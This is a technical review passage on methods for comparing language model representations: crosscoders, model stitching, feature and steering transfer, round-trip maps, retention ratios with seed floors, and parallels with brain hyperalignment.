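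Shportko and colleagues conclude that the partition concentrates the features most specific to one model but does not contain the whole difference between the models. They acknowledge that a better prompt might also have drawn tool use out of the base model, so the gain may not be a transfer of ability. Half the crosscoders' training texts were examples of tool use, which could have biased every reconstruction towards it.

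The DFC concentrated the effect in fewer latents. Amplifying one exclusive latent raised the tool-trained model's score by 65 percentage points. In a standard crosscoder, the best single latent raised it by 47.5 points, and 33 latents together raised it by 70. Across all settings, the effects of the two designs did not differ significantly ($p=0.51$). These figures come from 40 prompts and the best of many steering strengths, and the researchers have not repeated them on new prompts. If they hold up, the partition's practical benefit is that an auditor has fewer latents to examine.

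### Comparing dense and mixture-of-experts models

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) used designated shared latents to compare a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The researchers trained a small model of each kind on the same billion tokens of scientific text, code and stories.

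A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared although their two decoder vectors had cosines near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues took this to mean that the crosscoder overestimated what the models had in common. But independently trained models have unrelated axes, so we should expect cosines near zero even for features that both models have.

The researchers' remedy was to designate shared latents, which wrongly assumes that the two models have common axes. Reconstructions were poor when the penalty on these latents was set to the usual 10–20% of the ordinary penalty, so the researchers had to raise it to about 70%.

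Their final crosscoder explained 87% of the variance and had 3,226 latents exclusive to the dense model, 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model and 18,940 shared. They conclude that the mixture-of-experts model has fewer and more specialised features, but the counts are too uncertain to support this. The counts come from one pair of models and depend on cut-offs at relative norms of 0.3 and 0.7, although the norms did not fall into clear groups. A DFC would have avoided the problem of shared axes, but it couldn't have shown which model has more exclusive latents, because it fixes their number in advance.

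### Choosing a design for the expected difference

The DFC is the better choice for comparing two independently trained models, which are expected to differ broadly. It doesn't need common axes or equal widths, whereas Delta-Crosscoder needs both because it subtracts one model's activations from the other's. Designated shared latents also need common axes, and are better suited to broad changes within one model family, such as those between a base model and a chat model.

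Delta-Crosscoder has the best record among the crosscoders for changes that come from narrow fine-tuning. It makes sense to look at the activation differences directly first, since that requires no training and may already reveal what the fine-tuning was about.

When the kind of difference is unknown, one can start with a DFC with small partitions, because a feature that takes one of only a few exclusive latents is more likely to matter. Larger partitions can then add detail, and training with at least two or three seeds shows which details are stable. It also helps to train a BatchTopK crosscoder, which doesn't fix the number of exclusive latents beforehand. If it finds almost none while the DFC's partitions are full, most of the features in those partitions are probably shared by both models. A missed exclusive feature is harder to notice, because a feature that neither dictionary has room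 for remains in the reconstruction error of both.

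## Testing a map by transferring features and joining models

A map or dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still lose information that a model's later layers use. Functional tests check for such losses. One kind uses the map to transfer a probe, a steering direction or a whole autoencoder from one model to another, then checks whether it still works. Another runs the first layers of model A, maps the resulting activations, and feeds them to the last layers of model B. Researchers call this model stitching, and the map is the stitch.

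In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trace the method to Lenc and Vedaldi's 2015 work on image networks and describe the version that Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used in 2021. This version keeps both networks fixed, trains only a simple linear stitch, and counts the networks as compatible if the joined network is at least as accurate as B alone. Bansal and colleagues expected networks with very different internal representations to fail this test.

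### Joining small language models to larger ones

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined a small and a larger model from each of three families. They fitted two affine maps together, one in each direction, to predict one model's activations from the other's, with a penalty that pushed each map to undo the other. They did not train the maps on next-word prediction, so the joined model's performance is a fairly independent test of them. The table gives the joined model's loss on web text, where lower is better.

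| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Small, finished by large | Large, finished by small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

GPT-2 gave the best result. The medium model's later layers did almost exactly as well with the small model's activations as the small model's own later layers. The Gemma result is much weaker than it may look, because a loss of 3.28 instead of 2.36 means that the joined model gives the correct next token a probability 2.5 times lower, on geometric average, than the 9B model does.

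### Moving an autoencoder

The same maps can carry an SAE from the small model to the large one. The large model's activation $h_B$ goes down into the small model's space, through the SAE, and back up:

$$z=\sigma\big(W_{enc}(P_\downarrow h_B+b_\downarrow)+b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat h_B=P_\uparrow\big(W_{dec}\,z+b_{dec}\big)+b_\uparrow$$

Here $P_\downarrow$ and $P_\uparrow$ are the matrices of the two maps, $b_\downarrow$ and $b_\uparrow$ are their shifts, and $b_{dec}$ is a constant that the SAE adds to every reconstruction. Since every added step is affine, the result is a new SAE for the large model, with encoder $W_{enc}P_\downarrow$ and decoder $P_\uparrow W_{dec}$.

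Without more training, this SAE left 42% of the variance unexplained in Gemma 9B, compared with 21% for the original in the 2B model. In Pythia, the figures were 52% and 17%. This is partly because the SAE's latents can read and write only as many dimensions as the small model has.

The transferred SAE is a good starting point for training, however. For Pythia-160M, an SAE initialized this way reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less computation than one trained from scratch. Fitting the maps took only about 1% of the computation of a full SAE run. This saving applies only if the small model's SAE already exists. Chen and colleagues estimate that training both SAEs would save roughly 18 to 30% of the total computation.

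This shortcut is risky for an auditor. The transferred latents rotated less during training than randomly initialised ones, so the new dictionary stays close to the small model's features. If the auditor then matched the two dictionaries by decoder cosine, some of the agreement would come from their shared starting point. The same problem may explain the high matches in McCann's Pythia study.

### Which features transfer

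Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70M's full activations was about as accurate when transferred to Pythia-160M as a probe trained on Pythia-160M directly. Probes that used only a few SAE latents did worse, especially at recognising programming languages and human languages. Retraining these probes on the same transferred latents fixed this, so the latents still contained the necessary information and only the probes' original weights no longer fitted.

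To test steering, Chen and colleagues took the direction from English to another language and measured how often it made a Gemma model answer in that language. The table compares each model's own direction with the one mapped from the other model.

| Answers in the target language | 2B, own | 2B, from 9B | 9B, own | 9B, from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
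| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |

Directions for languages that are common in web text transferred better, probably because the researchers fitted the maps on web text. In the French row, the 9B model's own direction hardly worked but the mapped one did, so a model's own steering vector, which serves as the benchmark, is not always the best possible. The paper's summary score caps the ratio of the two at 1, so it doesn't show when the mapped direction works better.

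Chen and colleagues tested which kinds of feature transfer by having a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. They called a latent structural if it fired on every version of a sentence, and semantic otherwise. They then correlated each latent's contribution to the next-token prediction before transfer with its contribution afterward. In GPT-2, structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or badly. The researchers suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions for more specific meanings.

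A transferred feature can keep its original function and also gain a new one. One GPT-2 latent switches off an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. In the larger model it still did this, but it also switched a head on, which the researchers could not explain.

### Maps between model families

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, joined models from different companies by mapping the sender's last activation into the receiver's space and using only the receiver's output head, the matrix that turns the last activation into token scores. They tested the joined models on 100 four-choice questions from MMLU.

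| Sender and receiver | Sender alone | Receiver alone | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B into Llama-3-8B | 70% | 58% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B into Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 70% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B into Llama-3.2-1B | 58% | 42% | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-1B into Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 70% | 28% |

Gorbett and Jana conclude that mapping from a stronger to a weaker model works better than the reverse. The scores depend mostly on the sending model, as expected, because it does nearly all the computation and an output head can't add knowledge. The smaller gaps are also unreliable, because the test had only 100 questions. The same join from Llama to Qwen scored 58% in another of their experiments.

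Writing whole answers was harder. The best pairs produced coherent text, but language-model judges scored it only 60 to 70% as high as text from ordinary models. Among 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, quality correlated at 0.90 with how often the two tokenisers split text identically. The tokenisers matched on at least 67% of tokens in the successful pairs and at most 24% in the failures, so the correlation largely reflects the difference between these two groups. Other differences between model families could also contribute. A tokeniser mismatch also spoils the data for the map. A last activation mainly encodes the next token, so if two models split the text differently, the map has to pair activations that predict different tokens.

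In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) transferred labels instead. They used 500,000 shared texts to fit a map between the latents of a labelled SAE for Gemma 2 2B and individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. To test the map, they built a query from texts about a neuron's topic and checked whether the map led back to that neuron. With an orthogonal map, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.97, where 1 means the right neuron always came first.

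That is an easier test than searching a whole model. The chance level in the paper corresponds to a choice among 454 neurons, which the researchers had preselected for having reliable descriptions. When they instead queried with single latents and ranked texts by how well they fitted the latent, the average precision was 0.39 to 0.49, compared with 0.05 for chance. An atlas also has no labels for concepts that its own model lacks, so it can only help find known concepts in a new model.

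Steering with the atlas worked mainly in layers near the output. At layers 3 to 25, it achieved at most 9% of the possible increase in the share of on-topic answers, little more than random directions did. At layer 30 of 32, it achieved over 30%.

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, describe another way to transfer steering directions between model families. They express each model's direction by its relation to shared anchors and average the results over several models. Averaging should help with transfer, but it also removes the peculiarities of individual models that an auditor wants to see.

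### Why the results disagree

Results conflict most sharply over the middle layers. Chen and colleagues joined models there with moderate losses, whereas Gorbett and Jana got 0% on MMLU at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth, and conclude that linear compatibility exists only in the last one or two layers. But as Gorbett and Jana describe the test, they mapped a middle layer of one model to a middle layer of the other and fed the result directly to the output head, skipping the layers between. An output head often can't make good predictions even from its own model's middle layers, and they don't report checking this. The 0% scores may therefore be weak evidence about whether the middle layers match. They also write that these maps fitted the training pairs to machine precision. That is hardly possible with 1.55 million pairs and about 4,000 dimensions, so they are presumably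 describing how exactly the computer solved the regression equations.

Each pair of models in the Chen study shares a tokeniser and training data, which makes mapping between them easier than mapping between models from different families.

Some tests are also stricter than others. A probe needs the map to preserve only one direction, and steering near the output may only need to make some words more likely. Next-token loss depends on the whole activation, but the model always continues from correct text. In free generation, each error becomes part of the input for the next step. This difference could explain why small senders produced poor text in Gorbett and Jana's experiments, even within a family, while GPT-2 small did well when Chen's team measured only the loss.

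### Why success does not prove that models are the same

Smith and colleagues deliberately joined image networks that had learned different things. They trained one network on plain colour patches and another on grey handwritten digits. They joined the first layers of the colour network to the last layers of the digit network, and trained the stitch between them on colour patches to output "0" for red, "1" for green and so on. The joined network was 100% accurate, compared with 99% for the digit network on digits. By the usual criterion, the two networks are fully compatible, although the colour patches contained no digits.

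The researchers then replaced the sender with random noise. They drew a random vector for each class, scattered samples around it, and trained a stitch from these samples into a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At the last three joining points they tried, accuracy was 100%, compared with 76% for the original network on real photographs. A photograph network joined to one trained on birdsong also passed the test.

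The reason is geometric. If $K$ cluster centres $c_1,\dots,c_K$ are in general position and the space has at least $K-1$ dimensions, then some affine map $T$ satisfies

$$T(c_k)=r_k \quad\text{for every } k,$$

whatever the targets $r_k$ are. Ten classes in a space of hundreds of dimensions leave the stitch free to send each cluster wherever the receiver will give the right answer. Success shows that the sender separates the classes, but not what information it uses to do so.

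A language model has to distinguish tens of thousands of tokens, more than its activations have dimensions, so an affine stitch has much less freedom to create a match than in the image case. A multiple-choice test with four answers is closer to the image case. The language-model studies also fitted the map to activations instead of correct answers, which makes it harder for the map to create a match.

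*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes replacing the sender with an untrained network, a useful control that measures how much the stitch itself learns. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) responds to Smith's team by proposing a different training objective. It argues that stitches trained on the final output are too permissive, while stitches trained to match activations at the joint are too strict, because they also have to match directions that the receiver doesn't use. As a compromise, it trains the stitch to match the receiver's activations in every layer from the joint to the one before the output.

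Even a well-fitted map can pass because the receiving model fills in what the map leaves out. Suppose the map drops A's feature for legal language but carries over "court", "plaintiff" and "contract". B's next layers can infer from these that the text is legal, and the output will be right. Similarly, in steering, a mapped direction only has to push B roughly towards French, because B's own weights supply the remaining information. Comparing full output probabilities is therefore safer than comparing accuracy. SharedSAE's codes, for example, preserved most of a model's accuracy but noticeably changed its predictions.

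### Why failure does not prove that models differ

For example, both Gemma models have a Greek steering direction that works more than 80% of the time, but the direction mapped from the 2B model worked in only 4% of the 9B model's answers. Someone who tested only the transfer could have concluded that the 9B model has no such direction. The exclusivity score for dedicated crosscoders has the same weakness.

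The type of map alone can determine the result. In the atlas study, the orthogonal map had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97 for finding the right neuron. Plain linear regression scored 0.03 on the same models and texts, hardly better than chance. Puri and colleagues don't explain the gap, but it may arise because regression weights become unstable when thousands of inputs are correlated.

How well a map transfers features also depends on the texts used to fit it. Gorbett and Jana mapped Qwen's text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole texts, into the space of an OpenAI model and applied a classifier for types of question. The classifier was 96% accurate when the map was fitted on the classifier's own training questions, but 58% accurate when it was fitted on Wikipedia and film reviews. Chen and colleagues suspect that a similar problem explains their weak results in steering a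 chat model to follow formatting instructions, because their maps were never fitted on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat.

A failed transfer is little evidence that two models differ if the same procedure also fails between two versions of one model trained from different seeds. If the procedure works between seeds, the next steps are to refit the map with texts that activate the feature, try neighbouring layers, and train a probe for the feature directly on the receiving model. A difference in what the models represent is plausible only if the probe fails too.

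### Mapping there and back

A round-trip test uses only activations, so the receiving model can't help the result. It maps A's activations into B's space and back, then measures what is missing. In the topic-and-tone example, when B has no tone feature, the map to B deletes tone and the map back can't restore it.

For least-squares maps between centred activations, one can calculate what returns. With $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ the covariances within each model and $\Sigma_{AB}=\Sigma_{BA}^\top$ those between them, the round trip multiplies an activation by

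$$\Sigma_{AB}\,\Sigma_B^{-1}\,\Sigma_{BA}\,\Sigma_A^{-1}.$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix are the squares of the canonical correlations between the models. A feature along a direction with a correlation of 0.9 returns at 81% of its strength, one with a correlation of 0.5 returns at 25%, and one that B's activations don't predict at all disappears. A feature that is only weaker in B returns at full strength, because one map shrinks it and the other stretches it back. The round trip can therefore detect differences in content, but not differences in strength or in how B uses the feature.

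Sending a model's activations through another model and back can test whether the second model contains the first one's features, but only if researchers fit the two maps separately. Maps trained to undo each other can carry a feature through a model that lacks it. Chen and colleagues trained their maps this way and sent activations from each small model through the larger one and back. The loss rose by less than 1% in all three families, but because of how they trained the maps, this doesn't establish that the larger models contain everything in the smaller ones.

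To see how, suppose A's activations are $(u,v)$ and B's are $(u,0)$, so that B lacks the second feature and leaves one direction unused. Take the maps

$$(u,v)\mapsto(u,\varepsilon v) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (x,y)\mapsto(x,\,y/\varepsilon).$$

The round trip returns $(u,v)$ exactly. For a small $\varepsilon$, the first map still predicts B's activations almost perfectly, and the second predicts A's as well as any map could. The maps carry the feature through a direction that B never uses. Real models have few completely unused directions, but they have many with very little variance, which the maps can use in the same way.

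Mapping from the large model to the small one and back raised the loss by 1.4% for GPT-2, 4.7% for Pythia and 13% for Gemma. Some of this increase is unavoidable because the small models are narrower, and the average doesn't show which features were lost. To compare models, it is more useful to measure each feature's value on held-out texts before and after the mapping, and to compare the losses with those for two seeds of one model.

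### Swapping a chosen variable

A stricter test replaces only the part of an activation that carries one piece of information. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) trained small networks to read between 1 and 20 objects and then produce the same number of response tokens. Suppose network A has read seven objects and network B has read three. If we replace only the count in B's activation with the count from A's, B should produce seven response tokens.

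The method learns an orthogonal matrix for each network, with an overall scale, which turns the activations so that the count occupies the same few coordinates in both. A mask $D$ has ones for those coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The new activation for B is

$$h_B' = Q_B^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q_B h_B + D\,Q_A h_A\big].$$

The method rotates both activations into the common coordinates, replaces B's count with A's, and rotates the result back into B's own space. Training adjusts $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ so that the networks behave as the swapped count requires. The test measures how often they do so on new examples, and Grant reports the worse result of the two directions, A to B and B to A.

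Stitching replaces the whole activation, so it can use directions in A that don't affect A's behaviour. It also needs to find only one activation in B that produces each answer. Swapping has to work from A to B, from B to A, and between two activations of the same network, while the rest of the receiving activation varies. In one comparison, a stitch of rank 2 was already almost perfect, whereas swapping needed about four dimensions. One matrix per model is enough, as in generalized Procrustes analysis.

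The most informative result compares a recurrent network, which carries a running count forward in its activation, with a transformer, which recounts the objects at every step. Their activations scored as fairly similar on CKA and on a comparison of distances, but swapping activations between the networks mostly failed. The two networks hold related information but use it differently, and no similarity score for activations can show that difference.

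Grant also compared recurrent networks trained on different counting tasks, such as giving the number rounded to a multiple of three. Swapping a single number variable worked within each network but worked less well between networks trained on different tasks, so the networks did not represent the number in the same way.

A test on 1.5-billion-parameter language models is harder to interpret. Grant fine-tuned some copies on toxic text and others on harmless text. Swaps between two toxic models worked better than swaps between a toxic model and a harmless one. But success meant predicting text that the source model had generated, and a toxic model may be better at predicting another toxic model's text even without a swap.

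Swapping is still open to one of the objections to stitching. The matrices are still trained using the desired behaviour, so training could produce matrices that use a direction that normally plays no part in the computation but happens to produce the right output. Grant acknowledges this risk and limits it by keeping the swapped part small. Swapping also requires a variable named in advance and examples in which its value is known. An auditor can therefore use it to check a candidate that a crosscoder or a low overlap score has already turned up.

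## Checking whether a known difference survives alignment

A stitch or a swap can fail because of the map or because of the models, and it is hard to tell which without knowing in advance how the models differ. Researchers can measure how much a map erases by applying it to models with a known difference and checking how much of that difference remains. The toy test for dedicated crosscoders did this using artificial activations with planted concepts. The same check works on real networks if researchers control their training.

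### The procedure

1. Train two models that differ in one known way. One could fine-tune a copy of a model on documents about an invented fact, or add a second language to the training data, and keep everything else the same.
2. Set aside the inputs that should reveal the difference, and fit the map on other inputs. A map fitted on the revealing inputs can learn to cancel the difference on exactly those inputs.
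3. Train more copies of each model from different random seeds. The average difference between copies is the seed floor.
4. Measure the difference before mapping, with a quantity that one can compute inside each model separately. For a difference in geometry, this could be the cosine between "doctor" and "nurse" in each model. For a difference in content, it could be how accurately a linear classifier detects the feature from each model's activations.
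5. Apply the map and compute the same quantity from the mapped activations, both for the two models and for the seed copies. With a shared dictionary, use the activations it reconstructs from its latents.
6. Repeat the test with other kinds of map and with smaller differences, for example with a tenth as many documents about the invented fact. This shows how small a difference can get before the map loses it.
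7. Check that the difference affects behaviour, by asking both models about the invented fact or by steering along the direction that survived the mapping.

Let $D$ be the difference between the two models and $F$ the seed floor on the same measure. The retention ratio is the share of the excess over the floor that remains after mapping:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{D_{after}-F_{after}}{D_{before}-F_{before}}$$

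Suppose two models differ by 0.30 before mapping and by 0.16 after it, and the floor is 0.10 both times. The excess over the floor falls from 0.20 to 0.06, so the map retains 30% of the difference. Someone who ignored the floor would divide 0.16 by 0.30 and conclude that 53% had survived.

The ratio is less precise than the four figures used to calculate it. If each figure has an independent standard error of 0.02, the standard error of the 30% is about 15 percentage points. An estimate with that much error still shows that the map loses much of the difference, but it barely shows that the map keeps any. Using more seeds or starting with a larger difference makes the ratio more precise.

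A measure that ignores overall scale, such as a cosine, is best because a map that halves all distances would halve both the difference and the floor. The ratio would then drop to 50% even though the map had lost nothing.

In the earlier example of topic and tone, two inputs with the same topic and opposite tones have a cosine of 0 in model A and 0.92 in model B, where tone is weak. After a rotation from B to A, the cosine is still 0.92, so retention is 100%. After an affine map, the cosine falls to 0, matching model A, so retention is 0%. A rotation always passes this test if the measure depends only on distances and angles, so the test is most useful for maps that can stretch the space, for shared dictionaries, and for steps that people add around a rotation, such as cutting dimensions or pulling every model towards an average.

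### Why a good fit proves little

A map can lose a rare feature with almost no effect on its overall fit. Suppose a feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens and adds a vector of squared length $s^2$ whenever it is active. If the centred activations have an average squared length of $V$, the feature accounts for about

$$\frac{p\,s^2}{V}$$

of the variance. For a feature that is active on one token in 10,000, at a strength equal to that of an average activation ($s^2=V$), this comes to 0.01%. If a map explains 99% of the variance and then loses this feature completely, the figure falls to 98.99%. The assumed strength is also generous, since many features are usually active at once. If the feature is one of a hundred equally strong ones on a token, it accounts for only about 0.0001%.

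The test needs inputs chosen to activate the feature, because random inputs may contain it too rarely. A random sample of 20,000 tokens would contain the feature twice on average, and about one such sample in seven would not contain it at all.

Successful transfer of other features is no better as evidence. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 public image models on chest X-rays. On average, two models shared only 9.1% of an image's nearest neighbours. Yet classifiers for 14 medical findings kept 98.7% of their original score when a linear map fitted on 4,096 unlabelled X-rays was used to transfer them from one model to another. The paper also calls this figure retention, but it measures classifier performance and has no seed floor. As with the transferred probes described earlier, the map had to preserve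 only a few directions, and the models could still differ in many others.

### Adding a second language to English

*Double Trouble* comes closest to carrying out the procedure on language models. The researchers trained 40 models of 310 million parameters with the same architecture, tokeniser, training recipe and data source. They mainly compared models that learned only English with models that alternated between English and one of eight other languages (Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German), to test whether the second language changes how a model represents English concepts. For example, on a scale from white to red, a bilingual model might place "wedding dress" nearer to red than an English-only model does.

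The researchers fitted each map on 3,000 common English words and tested it on 1,000 other English concepts. They also wrote 50 contrasts before looking at any results, such as individualism and collectivism, or rice and bread. For each concept $w$ and each contrast, they calculated

$$\left|\,x^A_w\cdot u^A-x^B_w\cdot u^B\,\right|,$$

where $x_w$ is a model's activation for the concept and $u$ is the unit vector from one end of the contrast to the other in the same model. They averaged this over concepts and contrasts, and subtracted a seed floor based on three pairs of English-only models.

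A bilingual model must either train on less English than an English-only model or train for longer. The researchers therefore ran one set of comparisons with equal amounts of English (1,500 training steps, or about 50 million tokens) and another with equal total training (3,000 steps). They ran each set twice, once with the same English documents for both models and once with separate ones.

| What the two models have in common | English documents | Seed floor | Median excess | Excess relative to floor |
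|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | shared | 2.26 | 0.16 | 7% |
| Amount of English | separate | 2.26 | 0.18 | 8% |
| Total training | shared | 3.20 | 0.53 | 17% |
| Total training | separate | 3.20 | 0.32 | 10% |

The excess was positive in all 32 comparisons. It appeared at the first checkpoint, after 500 steps, and persisted to the end of training. Different languages could also move the same concept towards opposite ends of a contrast.

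On average, the excess was largest in the middle layers, even when the researchers scaled all activations to the same length. They needed this check because the measure depends on length. In the comparisons with shared documents, the average excess rose from 0.014 for the vectors that represent tokens at the input to 0.386 for the activations computed from them. The floor rose almost as steeply, so the excess relative to the floor rose only from about 11% to 14%.

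### How much the maps had to do with it

The paper reports that the difference survived alignment, but for rotations the formula guarantees this. A rotation turns a model's activations and its contrast directions together, so their dot product stays the same. The excess was 0.386 whether the researchers fitted the rotation to input vectors or to later activations, and it would have been 0.386 without any rotation. For the same reason, fitting the rotation on 500 words instead of 3,000 could not change the result. This makes the measure a good choice for step 4 of the procedure, but its stability is not evidence about rotations.

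The affine map can change the measure, so it does test whether the difference survives alignment. The excess was 0.386 before the map and 0.580 after it. Retention was therefore about 150%, meaning the models looked more different after the map.

Scale could explain much of this increase. With the rotation, adding the floor back gives an average raw difference of about 3.12. If the researchers subtracted the same floor from the affine result, its raw difference was 3.31, only 6% higher. A map that lengthened the relevant differences by 6% would produce the whole rise. Recomputing the floor with affine maps would have prevented this, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers did so.

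Scale is probably not the whole explanation, though, because two other measures, which ignore overall length, also rose. The excess disagreement about each concept's 25 nearest neighbours went from 0.015 to 0.027, and the excess difference in cosines between concepts went from 0.042 to 0.052. The affine map must therefore have changed angles as well.

A likely reason is that the researchers fitted the affine map only to the input vectors and then applied it to later activations, where different directions may need stretching. The map may also have overfitted, since 3,000 words is a small sample for fitting a linear map in 768 dimensions. Even on the input vectors, it raised the excess disagreement about neighbours of new words from 0.029 to 0.097. So this affine map did not erase the difference, but one fitted at each layer might. Testing that would require no new models, but the seed copies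 would have to go through the same kind of map.

### How far the second language explains the difference

The effect is small compared with seed variation. Two English-only models trained from different seeds disagree on 77% of a concept's 25 nearest neighbours, and adding a language raises this to 79%. The floor set by seed variation is also uncertain. With equal amounts of English, the comparisons between seeds had a standard deviation of 0.18, slightly more than the median excess of 0.16. All the comparisons in that setting subtract the same floor, so if the few English-only models were unusually alike, every excess would be too high. The agreement across eight languages is therefore weaker evidence than eight independent results. Each bilingual condition also has only one seed, so a concept that moves one way with Chinese and the other way with French might do the reverse in another run.

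Training length is a second possible cause. The seed floor rises from 2.26 to 3.20 when English-only models train for twice as long. In the comparison with equal amounts of English, the bilingual model trained twice as long as both its partner and the models that set the floor. The extra training alone could produce an excess of 0.16. The comparison with equal total training avoids this problem, but there the bilingual model saw half as much English. No comparison rules out both explanations at once. Training a model on the same English plus 1,500 steps of something other than a second natural language, such as computer code, would help separate them.

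The control words also suggest a broad change. The researchers included 100 common physical terms, such as body parts, which they expected to depend less on culture. The excess for these words was 0.483, higher than the 0.386 for the main concepts. They therefore describe the result as a general change in representation rather than a specifically cultural one.

The study has no behavioural test, as the paper acknowledges. One could ask each model to complete a sentence about a bride's dress and compare the probabilities of "white" and "red". If the shift in activations predicted the shift in probabilities across many concepts, the difference would matter despite being small relative to the floor.

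### A null crosscoder

Researchers can compute the retention ratio only for a known difference. For unknown differences, they can count how many their method reports when none exist. Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) built such a control in *CHRONOLENS*, a study of how parliamentary language has changed since 1803. They ran speeches in five languages through a fixed language model and trained crosscoders on the activations, with a separate decoder for each language or historical period instead of for each model.

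They call a latent specific to one language or period if its decoder vector there is at least four times as long as in any other. To see how many specific latents arise by chance, they train a second, null crosscoder of the same size in the same way, but fill every slot with activations drawn at random from the pooled data. The slots labelled German and Polish then contain the same mixture, so any specific latent is a false positive. They rely on the real crosscoder's specific latents only if there are at least twice as many as in the null crosscoder. Otherwise, they treat the distinction between shared and specific features as unsupported, but do not conclude that the languages or periods are the same.

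Requiring twice as many specific latents as the null crosscoder is a lenient standard. If the real crosscoder has 100 and the null one has 50, up to half of the 100 might have appeared by chance. Bhatia and colleagues therefore also apply latent scaling, the check that exposed latents wrongly identified as exclusive to one model in the Gemma crosscoder. They relabel any latent that fails this check as "shared".

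This control transfers easily to a base model and its fine-tuned version, since the two have roughly the same axes. For each text, one would randomly choose which model's activation goes into which slot. With unrelated models, shuffling would put activations with incompatible axes into the same slot, and the crosscoder would have trouble reconstructing either. The seed control suggested earlier for dedicated crosscoders is more suitable for unrelated models.

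### Residuals from a consensus

With several models, one can also look at what remains after rotating them all towards their average by generalized Procrustes analysis. If $R_m$ is the rotation for model $m$ and $G$ is the consensus, the residual for input $j$ is

$$r_{jm}=\left\|(X_mR_m)_j-G_j\right\|.$$

This gives a table with a row for each input and a column for each model. If every value in a row is high, all the models disagree on that input, and if only one is high, that model treats the input unusually.

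*Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* applies this to four vision models and 1,024 Wikipedia images. To test whether the residuals depend on the particular models, the researchers left out each model in turn and checked whether the average residuals of the other three predicted how far it was from their consensus. The correlations were between 0.21 and 0.43. Disagreement is thus partly a property of the image, and a high residual doesn't by itself mean that a model has an unusual feature. An auditor should first subtract each input's average residual across the models, then look for high values in what is left.

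Similarity between the vision models and language models was also higher, by up to a factor of two, on images where the vision models agreed with each other. The choice of test inputs can therefore change a similarity score about as much as changing the model would.

The set-up could distort the residuals in two ways. Two of the four models are CLIP and a fine-tuned version of CLIP, so the consensus lies closer to them, and the other two look more unusual than they would in a more varied group. The researchers also fitted the rotations on the same images they used to measure the residuals. With only 1,024 images in 1,536 dimensions, overfitting probably makes the residuals understate the disagreement between models.

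### Individual differences between brains

Neuroscientists have studied the same problem for longer. Two people may process the same information in slightly different places in the cortex, so comparing their brain scans point by point mixes differences in location with differences in processing. Hyperalignment treats the activity at each location as one coordinate and uses Procrustes rotations to bring people's responses to the same film into a common space. This makes their responses look more alike, but it may also remove real differences between individuals.

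Feilong, Nastase and colleagues (2018), in *Reliable individual differences in fine-grained cortical functional architecture*, tested whether differences between people survive alignment, using 20 people who watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in a scanner. They built the common space from 11 other people, fitted each person's map on the first half of the film and compared people on the second half. For each small patch of cortex, they measured how similar each pair of people was in two separate parts of that half. The correlation between the two sets of similarities, which measures how reliable the individual differences are, averaged 0.540 with anatomical alignment alone and 0.693 after hyperalignment. It rose in 82.1% of the patches.

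In a later review, *Hyperalignment*, Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020) note that the differences between people become much smaller after hyperalignment, but the remaining ones become more reliable. The gain in reliability comes from fine-grained patterns within a region. Reliability was about the same with either method for averages over whole patches.

If reliability is the share of variation that is stable, the ratio of stable variation to noise nearly doubled, from about 1.2 to 2.3. But hyperalignment may still have removed some of the stable differences. Suppose the variation consists of 54 units of stable difference and 46 of noise, for a reliability of 0.54. A map that reduced these to 27 and 12 would raise the reliability to 0.69 while deleting half of the stable difference. A full check should therefore report both reliability and retention, which measures how much of the stable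 difference remains.

A twin study comes closer to measuring retention, because the researchers knew how closely people were related. In *Heritability of movie-evoked brain activity and connectivity*, Gruskin, Vieira and colleagues (2026) analysed scans of 178 people, including 51 pairs of identical twins and 34 pairs of fraternal twins. Identical twins' brain responses to films were 59% more similar than those of unrelated people. The researchers then estimated heritability, the share of variation that genetic relatedness accounts for, with and without hyperalignment. Hyperalignment lowered estimated heritability, even though the researchers fitted the alignment maps on scans from a different day.

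So hyperalignment erased part of a real difference. Gruskin and colleagues attribute the loss to genetic influence on where the brain processes information, because hyperalignment is designed to remove differences in location. Whether this is a fault depends on the research question. Location in the brain is part of the anatomy and can be inherited, but the axes in most language models are largely arbitrary, so removing differences between them matters much less.

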